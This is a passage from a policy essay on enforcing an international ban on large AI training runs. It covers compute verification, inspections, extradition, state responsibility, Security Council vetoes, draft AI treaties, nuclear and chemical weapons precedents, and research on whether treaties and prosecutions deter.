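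Suppose that in the third week a technician reports that the chips are not serving customers, and the power meter records a pattern of electricity use typical of AI training.

### What is ready

Baker and colleagues examined six verification methods. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and need relatively little preparation. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A government determined to cheat could probably get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

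Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in training methods and developers who split training among many small sites. Governments do not seem to have begun that effort in earnest. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

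Researchers have proposed many verification methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the nuclear inspectors' methods for lessons AI inspectors could use.

Most of this research is about how one government can verify that a rival is not cheating, which is a harder problem than the one in the fictional case. Here the host state wants to enforce the law, and its police can enter the building and take the records. The missing technology would matter far more if the company had trained the model in its home country.

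### From an alarm to an inspection

The technician's report and the meter reading justify a visit, but they would not be enough to convict anyone. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects a regular cycle of work, which some legitimate jobs also produce. A company that processes a large batch of queries overnight might trigger a false detection.

An alarm can be strong enough to justify an inspection but far too weak to support a criminal conviction. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 data centres, one of which is training illegally. The researchers set their longer test, which combines many five-minute readings, to give a false alarm at no more than 0.1% of honest sites. That could still mean about one false alarm among the other 999, so an alarm would be about as likely to point to an honest company as to the guilty one.

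| Evidence | What it could justify | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Adding a site to the inspection list | What anyone ran on the chips |
| Power readings | A question to the company, then a visit | That the work was training, and how much of it there was |
| Cloud contracts and bills | A visit | How hard the chips worked |
| A whistleblower's report | A visit, and perhaps a search warrant | Anything the witness did not see |
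| Training logs and saved copies of the model | Criminal charges | That the logs are genuine, and who knew the total |

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages: asking for an explanation, investigating the site more closely, demanding more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, having the chips switched off until they know the answer. Baker and colleagues also note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear inspections. A criminal court could not convict the scientist of illegal training on that basis, though it could punish the refusal if the convention made obstruction a separate offence.

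An inspection can take days or months to arrange. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that faces a surprise "challenge inspection" must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but no country had requested one by the early 2020s. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors first saw it the following February. If inspectors took six months to reach the company's site, it would already have finished its 60-day run and left.

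Permanent monitoring would avoid the delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. A national regulator could also enter the site the next morning under its own law. The main risk at this stage is that the host government would hesitate to disturb a valuable foreign customer.

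International inspectors would make the findings more credible abroad. The home state would try to dismiss them as politically motivated, which is harder when they come from a neutral institution. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from a treaty institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two countries (Uppsala University, 2026).

Inspectors also have to check that the machines are real, not just count them. American prosecutors allege that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and then lied to a visiting official about the real ones, which had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

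### From an inspection to proof

Once the inspectors suspect a crime, the police should take over, because evidence that a regulator can use may be inadmissible at trial. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had denied a fair trial to Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness, because prosecutors had used answers that government inspectors had legally forced him to give. The court did not extend this protection to documents that police obtain with a warrant. In the fictional case, the training logs would therefore be safer evidence than anything the scientist was forced to tell an inspector.

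The prosecutor must first prove that the total number of operations reached 10^26. The bills cover 100,000 chips for 60 days, but chips can sit idle. If each chip averaged less than about 1.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half the speed assumed above, the total stayed under 10^26 and nobody committed the offence. The prosecutor should be able to work out the actual average from the logs, provided that they are complete and accurate.

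Experts could test the logs by rerunning part of the training. They would load a saved copy of the model, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues think this kind of method could work, but it still needs reliable ways to spot records forged to pass the test. It also needs a secure computing cluster that both sides trust. Without one, the company could object that the prosecution's experts might steal its model.

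The prosecutor must also prove that the scientist knew about the total and the missing licence. A signed plan for the run would be strong evidence, as would testimony from an engineer who had warned the scientist. But the company's internal messages are probably on servers in the home state, which has no duty under the convention to hand them over. Even friendly governments are slow to answer requests for such records. President Obama's review group on surveillance reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic records.

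The UN cybercrime convention would help more with records inside the host state. Its powers to collect data within a country cover any crime that requires electronic evidence, according to the University of Navarra's *The UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but the police could use them only if the host state had written them into its law.

Chip-smuggling cases suggest how long the host state might take to bring charges. Prosecutors charged Sun about three months after the alleged deception of the inspector, although the scheme had begun around October 2023. He pleaded guilty in October 2026, seven months after being charged. The wait was longer for Greg Lui, a Californian accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China, who was arrested on 1 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).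 Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300 million* (2026) reports that the alleged exports went through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. At least 21 months passed between the last alleged export and the arrest.

### Arrest, extradition and trial

A court in the host state issues a warrant for the scientist, and that state's National Central Bureau asks Interpol for a Red Notice. The scientist's home state protests. Interpol's staff weigh the protest against the convention and decide to publish the notice. The scientist books a flight without knowing about it.

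Something similar happened to Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief. An American court issued a warrant for her on 22 August 2018, and Canadian police arrested her while she was changing planes on 1 December, according to Global News. The United States relied on its extradition treaty with Canada. A government that knows a suspect's route can use such a treaty without depending on Interpol. If the fictional scientist stayed at home or took a direct flight, the case could end here.

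The scientist can accept extradition or fight it. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, dropped his objections and was in American custody nine days after his arrest in the Bahamas in December 2022. Mike Lynch, the founder of the British software company Autonomy, fought extradition on an American fraud charge after police arrested him in London in February 2020, and Britain did not hand him over until May 2023. The scientist would probably fight, arguing that the charge was political or that the transit state's licensing law differed from the host state's.

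Pressure from the defendant's home state could end the case before a judge ruled on it. After China detained two Canadians, the case against Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou ended in a deal instead of a trial, and American prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2022, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US drops charges against Huawei exec Meng Wanzhou* (2022).

If the transit state surrenders the scientist, an ordinary criminal court in the host state hears the case. The International Criminal Court has no role unless states have added the offence to the list of crimes it can try. If the transit state refuses, the convention obliges it to submit the case to its own prosecutors, who would need logs and witnesses from the host state. The host state could also put the company on trial and seize any of its property still in the country. But a conviction wouldn't recover the finished model,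 which the company would by then have copied to its servers at home.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried about ten months after his extradition. Lynch's trial ended thirteen months after his, with an acquittal. With those cases as a guide, the scientist's case might take this long:

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Tip to inspection | 5 days | 6 months |
| Inspection to charges | 3 months | 21 months |
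| Warrant to arrest | 3 months | Never, if the scientist avoids member countries |
| Arrest to surrender | 9 days | 39 months |
| Surrender to verdict | 10 months | 13 months |

The quick path takes about a year and a half, but it assumes good luck at every step, especially that the suspect agrees to extradition. The slow path takes nearly seven years, even if the arrest comes after three months, and appeals could add more.

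A conviction might not bring a long sentence either. In June 2026, a federal court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Would enforcement need a police state?

In The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, Ben Goertzel said that controlling AGI worldwide would require "1984-style fascist enforcement". He argued that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, needs only computers. As AI advances, a given level of intelligence will require fewer computers, and people can log on to decentralised networks from anywhere.

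Goertzel is right that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips and that the final run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. A site of that size is far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a developer could also split a large run among several innocent-looking data centres.

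The leading developers, however, have used the savings to train bigger models. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a cluster of about 100,000 chips, while DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000. The first company to reach a new level of ability has usually needed an enormous site, while those that follow need smaller ones. Inspections therefore work best against the leaders and become less effective as others catch up.

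If the eight-month trend continued, a model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 chips after a little over two years and 1,000 after about four and a half. More sites would need watching as the clusters shrank. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

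Goertzel's comparison with *1984* is exaggerated for the largest sites. The IAEA already applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations without running a police state, and there may be no more large data centres than that. His warning is much more convincing for small clusters. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100 chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 cards would reach that threshold. Checking that nobody had connected 50 gaming cards would mean intruding on many private homes and businesses.

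Governments might leave small clusters out of the treaty. They made a similar exception in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where checking compliance required intrusive inspections, according to War on the Rocks.

The best reply to Goertzel is that the supply of chips can be controlled, because it depends on far fewer places. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Tracking would still work as the computing limit fell, because anyone who wanted even a few chips would have to divert them from the monitored supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert factories might eventually become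 practical, but are unlikely to in the next few years.

Some chips would escape the controls. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. If a server with eight H100 chips costs about $300,000, that sum would buy more than 60,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster. Limiting an illegal developer to 1,000 chips would still delay a month-long training run the size of today's largest by about four and a half years, assuming the eight-month trend holds. The delay would be closer to two years if the developer trained for ten months.

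Criminal trials are too slow to provide a similar delay. By the end of the scientist's slow case, the same trend would have cut the number of chips needed to repeat the illegal run from 100,000 to fewer than 100. The trend may not last that long, but the host state would be unwise to rely on the verdict to stop anyone else from training the same model.

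## What if the violator is a state, or a state refuses to join?

If a government orders an illegal training run, the police who would normally arrest the suspects work for the offender. Other countries could still charge the scientists and officials, and might catch a few of them abroad, but the project would carry on without them. To stop it, those countries would have to pressure the government itself, and criminal law gives them no way to do that.

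### Why a court cannot convict a state

At Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that only states could break international law. The judges rejected this in 1946 and wrote that men, not abstract entities, commit such crimes. A state cannot go to prison, and a heavy fine would fall on its population, including people who opposed its AGI project. The International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts rules for the UN, considered a category of state crimes for more than twenty years but dropped it before finishing its articles on state responsibility in 2001.

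State responsibility is closer to civil liability. A state that breaks an obligation must stop and repair the damage. Acts of its ministries, armed forces and government laboratories count as its own. A private company's acts usually count only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts have interpreted this test narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts. A government could likewise fund an AGI company without being responsible for the company's illegal training run. A convention could close this gap by requiring each state party to prevent violations by anyone on its territory.

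Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so the convention would also need a clause allowing its parties to sue one another there. Even then, a state that won might gain little. The court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including mining Nicaragua's harbours, and ordered it to pay compensation. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government, without receiving the compensation.

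An injured state can also take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, provided they are proportionate and do not involve force. But a secret AGI project might endanger everyone without injuring any particular country, and the International Law Commission left open whether states that have not been injured may take countermeasures. The convention should specify whether they may.

### Leaders during and after their time in office

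In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, accusing him of inciting attacks on Tutsi people. The International Court of Justice ruled two years later that Belgium had violated the immunity he held as foreign minister and had to cancel the warrant. France's highest court applied the same rule in July 2025, when it annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in Syria because he was still president when French judges issued it. Assad had since lost power and fled to Russia, and the judges soon issued a new warrant.

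Waiting for a leader to leave office may be acceptable when the aim is to punish a past atrocity. It would be much less useful against an AGI project, because the leader could finish the project before leaving.

Former leaders keep their immunity for official acts, and ordering a national AI project is an official act. The best precedent for overcoming this immunity is the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, whom British police arrested in London in 1998. The House of Lords decided that he could face extradition for torture, partly because the torture convention defines torture as a crime involving officials. Immunity would have made the treaty nearly useless against the people it was written for. Britain sent him home in 2000 because of his health. An AGI convention could likewise define its offence to include official acts and state that immunity for those acts ends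 when the official leaves office, but governments that hope to build AGI would have an obvious reason to leave that clause out.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can order sanctions against a state or authorise force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). The UN Charter requires a Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute it is party to, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto such measures against its own AGI programme.

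That leaves only the states that no permanent member will protect. Libya was in this position over the Lockerbie bombing, but a permanent member may later decide to protect such a state, as happened with North Korea.

### What happened with North Korea, Iran and Syria

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it told the IAEA's inspectors it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, but their samples suggested it had done so several times. It refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and the agency reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.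 North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them until 2017. North Korea tested five more bombs during those years and now probably has dozens. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

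Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid nuclear work for 18 years, as inspectors established after the Natanz site was exposed in 2002. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions began that December. A resolution the following March also froze the assets of named individuals, including the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, without charging any of them with a crime. This is probably the closest the Council has come to punishing people for working on a forbidden technology for their own government. Fakhrizadeh died in a 2020 attack that Iran blamed on Israel.

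In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then broke the limits one by one. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. UN sanctions returned in September. At the end of 2025, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

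In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, Syria. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Foreign ships carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 contractors under international supervision had destroyed everything Syria had declared.

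But Syria had not declared everything. Another sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2014, Russia and China had vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. Inspectors gained fuller access only after Assad fell in December 2024, and they believe more than 100 sites may need checking.

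In all three countries inspectors found strong evidence of cheating, but other governments disagreed about how to respond, and no court convicted a leader. The most successful measures were bargains, including one in Syria in 2013 that was backed by a threat. Each gained several years. A similar delay might be very valuable with AGI if researchers used the time to make the technology safer, but a country that already had the chips could break out of such a bargain in months.

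The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded to the Syrian vetoes in a way worth copying. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. No member has a veto over such decisions. If the members of an AGI convention could decide by a similar vote that a state had broken it, one powerful ally could not prevent the finding, though it could still block UN sanctions.

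### What the draft AI treaties would do to a state

Few people drafting treaties on advanced AI rely on criminal law. The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the sample offence.

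A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites.

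Article XII of the draft would let any party act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence. It could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Enforcement between the two main parties would therefore depend on each believing that the other might attack.

A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face an attack afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members would not have to enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

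Article IX of the draft agreement would require each party to pass laws that punish individuals severely enough to deter researchers from forbidden work. It does not specify prison, but its notes cite a 1946 American law that made disclosing atomic secrets punishable by imprisonment. A footnote suggests that states might widen crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build a superintelligence at humanity's expense. This is the closest the draft comes to the 2023 proposal, and it would have the usual problem of proving intent. Article II avoids that problem for states by assuming that any unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence. A criminal court could hardly assume this about a defendant, who is presumed innocent.

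*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which development could continue unless national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, determined that testing had revealed an unacceptable risk. In that case, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. The rules would ideally cover military projects too.

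The proposal's weakness is that a government might be judging its own programme. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to recognise one another's results, because the most intrusive tests may be possible only in the developer's own country. They also report that the British institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. If a government said its military model had passed, other countries might be unable to check, and the proposal includes no sanction for lying.

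The third proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), is closest to the framework convention that the former Assembly presidents' panel recommended. It was written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A protocol on safety would forbid states to allow, in territory they effectively control, the development of any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. This would cover a government that shelters a private project as well as one that runs its own. Systems that were very risky but still tolerable could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a body to settle disputes but concede that the enforcement procedures need more work.

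| Draft | Who decides that there is a problem | What happens to the state | Penalties for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The United States and China together, though any party may act alone | Sanctions, loss of hardware, military action as a last resort | Yes, under each party's own law |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | A duty to make the developer pause | None proposed |
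| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Left for negotiation | Left for negotiation | None among the suggested obligations |

None of these enforcement provisions involves Interpol. An earlier proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also followed arms control, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a moratorium on dangerous AI. Scholefield and colleagues put their proposed limit at 10^21 operations, far below the training runs of today's leading models.

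The drafters' choice makes sense because they most fear a race between governments, and a treaty can require states to stop a project without waiting for a trial. But MIRI's Article IX shows that the two approaches can be combined, as they are in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The right to invade

The retired OECD specialist who answered Question 15 for The Millennium Project would have gone further than any of these drafts, giving enforcers the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if nothing less would stop it from producing a "doomsday device". In answer to another question, the same person said that the treaty should deal only with this danger and leave states as much sovereignty as possible, so that nobody could use it to take over the world. The two answers are alarming but consistent, since the treaty they describe would have one narrow purpose and no limit on the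 force used to achieve it.

If the premise is true, the argument follows, because a war that kills thousands is better than a machine that kills everyone. But governments would have to act before they knew whether it was true, and they have been wrong before. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, although UN inspectors had been back in the country for months without finding any. American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion either. Judging a model's abilities from outside is harder than detecting a store of nerve gas.

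The invasion would also normally be illegal. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII of the MIRI agreement stretches self-defence to cover pre-emptive action against AI projects. Israel made a similar argument after it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, and the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. States could agree among themselves to accept such strikes, but a country outside the treaty would not have consented to them, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

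Even a government that ignored the law could not safely invade the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the leading AI developers. A right to invade could be used mainly against weaker countries, and it would give them another reason to want nuclear weapons. An invading army might also arrive too late, since the developers could first copy a finished model to another country.

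The MIRI draft avoids some of these problems. It bars regime change and annexation, and requires an attacker to explain its actions publicly and to stop once the threat has ended. A strike on a data centre would also kill far fewer people than an invasion. The draft also commits its parties not to regard such strikes as provocative, but it is very hard to believe that either Washington or Beijing would keep that promise after the other had bombed one of its data centres.

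### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government is known to have backed a binding convention on AGI by the end of November 2026. The Holy See came closest in December 2023, when Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on AI in general.

The main UN forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead it. The dialogue is for exchanging good practices and finding common approaches, not for negotiating a treaty, but a government that wanted treaty negotiations could use the session to look for allies.

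The United States is the clearest opponent of a UN regime. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The government has preferred voluntary promises at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, and it does not limit what the American government may build.

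China is more supportive of the UN. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted its support for a UN-led process to create an international institution for AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But supporting an institution is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories or foreign courts try Chinese officials. China also has a Security Council veto to protect, and it has been among the strongest defenders of state sovereignty at the UN.

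The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they would set up a protocol on the most advanced models, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The talks could lead to limits that both countries accept, as Soviet and American talks did for nuclear missiles. Those missile agreements relied on each side monitoring the other and did not involve criminal courts.

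GCSP thinks the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic risks. It notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for managing them, while Brazil and South Korea have passed AI laws. India and many poorer countries care more about who gets access to the best models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* is less optimistic. It reports that the advanced economies spent much of their summer summit on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Cooperation on those subjects may build trust, but it does not require anyone to stop building AGI.

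The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, and in 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, as did the United States under President Biden. Neither text would do much about a secret state project, because the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the treaty excludes national defence. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

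### A convention without the leading powers

Other countries could go ahead without the states that refuse to join. The UN General Assembly voted to start negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban despite the objections of most nuclear powers, and 122 states adopted the treaty in 2017. It came into force in 2021, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined or given up a warhead because of it. The 1997 ban on landmines had more effect. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and even some that stayed out stopped exporting mines. But most armies could manage without landmines, while the leading AI powers regard AI as essential.

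Members of an AGI convention would have one advantage over the countries that banned nuclear weapons, because AI companies want to sell to them. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they cover trade or finance and include enforcement. They also describe a plan by Trager and others under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A company in a country that refused to join would then lose customers.

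The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed something similar in 2026 in its Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to Commbox's *The Essential Convergence*, developers would have to meet the safety conditions of the countries that import their models, and Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates could combine their bargaining power. According to GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), diplomats, parliamentarians, scientists and others met at the report's launch in Geneva on 6 July to discuss what AI governance could learn from the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control.

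Market pressure could work without the Security Council or the consent of the developer's government. The importing countries would have to act together, though, and some would be tempted to drop out for early access to a better model. Market pressure would also have little effect on a military laboratory, which has nothing to sell. Against such a laboratory, the members' best remaining tool would be to withhold chips and the machines that make them, which would require the cooperation of a few suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States has close security ties with all four, so they would find it far easier to cut off China than to cut off the United States.

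## Would the threat of prosecution change what developers do?

No country is known to have prosecuted anyone for building an AI system that was too powerful, so there is no direct evidence on whether the threat of prosecution would deter developers. The nearest evidence comes from research on treaties, the International Criminal Court and corporate crime. It suggests that threats of punishment sometimes change behaviour, mainly when people think punishment is likely and can still avoid it by stopping.

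### Treaties with and without enforcement

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year review of whether treaties achieve their aims. His team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of the 82 better studies. Trade and finance treaties generally worked, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm.

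Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. But its examples of enforcement are financial sanctions on countries and expulsion from treaty bodies, so the finding supports trade restrictions on a state that breaks an AGI convention more than it supports prosecuting an engineer. Governments may also accept penalties more readily in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

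Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to be more effective, possibly because a large group has to weaken the text to reach agreement. This is a reason to start with the countries that have the chips and the developers rather than with the whole UN. The effects were largest when states signed a treaty, smaller when they ratified it and absent when it came into force. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that successful treaties work mainly by changing norms. If so, negotiating an AGI convention might influence developers before any court could try them.

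### Killings and the International Criminal Court

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945. They counted the civilians whom government forces deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011, and controlled for differences such as whether a war was under way and how democratic the country was. Their model predicts that a government belonging to the court would have killed about 53 civilians where one outside it would have killed 100. One more investigation a year over three years was associated with about 43% fewer killings.

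Governments that planned to stop killing civilians may have been more willing to join the court, so the court might not have caused the whole difference. Jo and Simmons compared members with similar non-members and got much the same results, but they concede that this cannot remove every hidden difference between the two groups.

Their evidence on rebel groups was weaker. In a correction, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that they had counted some of the rebel data twice. After they fixed the error, a country's membership was associated with more killing by rebels, and the effect of the prosecutor's actions was only marginally significant. The results for governments did not change.

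Later research is mixed. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* cites work finding that the court deters rebels better than governments, the opposite of what Jo and Simmons found. The work it cites also found that the court does not seem to prevent sexual violence. Dancy's *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (2024) describes contrasting results in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The recruitment of child soldiers rose around the time of Thomas Lubanga's conviction in 2012, but violence declined when another militia leader, Bosco Ntaganda, surrendered the next year.

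The timing of a threat may explain some of this. *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026) examined killings by Venezuelan security forces before and after two steps towards prosecution. When six countries referred Venezuela to the International Criminal Court in September 2018, weekly killings by forces under the president's command dropped by about 32%, while killings by local forces, which were less exposed to the court, did not change significantly. There was no drop when the prosecutor concluded in December 2020 that crimes against humanity had probably taken place.

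Their explanation is that in 2018 the Venezuelan government could still hope to avoid prosecution by killing fewer people, while by 2020 its leaders thought only staying in power would protect them. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a working paper that covers one country and has not been peer reviewed, and Venezuelan politics changed a great deal between the two dates. Miller (2023), in *Without an army*, similarly explains the court's effect through "assurance", which in this kind of research means convincing people they will escape punishment if they behave.

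AI executives probably resemble the governments in these studies more than the rebels. Jo and Simmons found that membership reduced killing most where governments depended on foreign aid or faced growing human rights groups, and AI companies similarly depend on investors, customers and staff. However, a soldier who shoots civilians usually knows that most people consider it a crime. Many developers believe that building AGI will help humanity, so a warrant might win them admirers as well as disgrace them.

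### Prosecuting people for corporate crime

Research on companies is more relevant but less reliable. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Neither new laws nor punishments had a significant effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect in some types of study but not others. Only combinations of several measures worked consistently.

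The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review. It has high confidence in the same team's earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), but its search for studies dates from summer 2012, before the present AI industry existed. Braithwaite (2016), replying to the later review in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised it as diligent but noted that most of its tests had limits. He is an interested party, because the review recommends his own approach, "responsive regulation", in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties if a company keeps breaking the rules.

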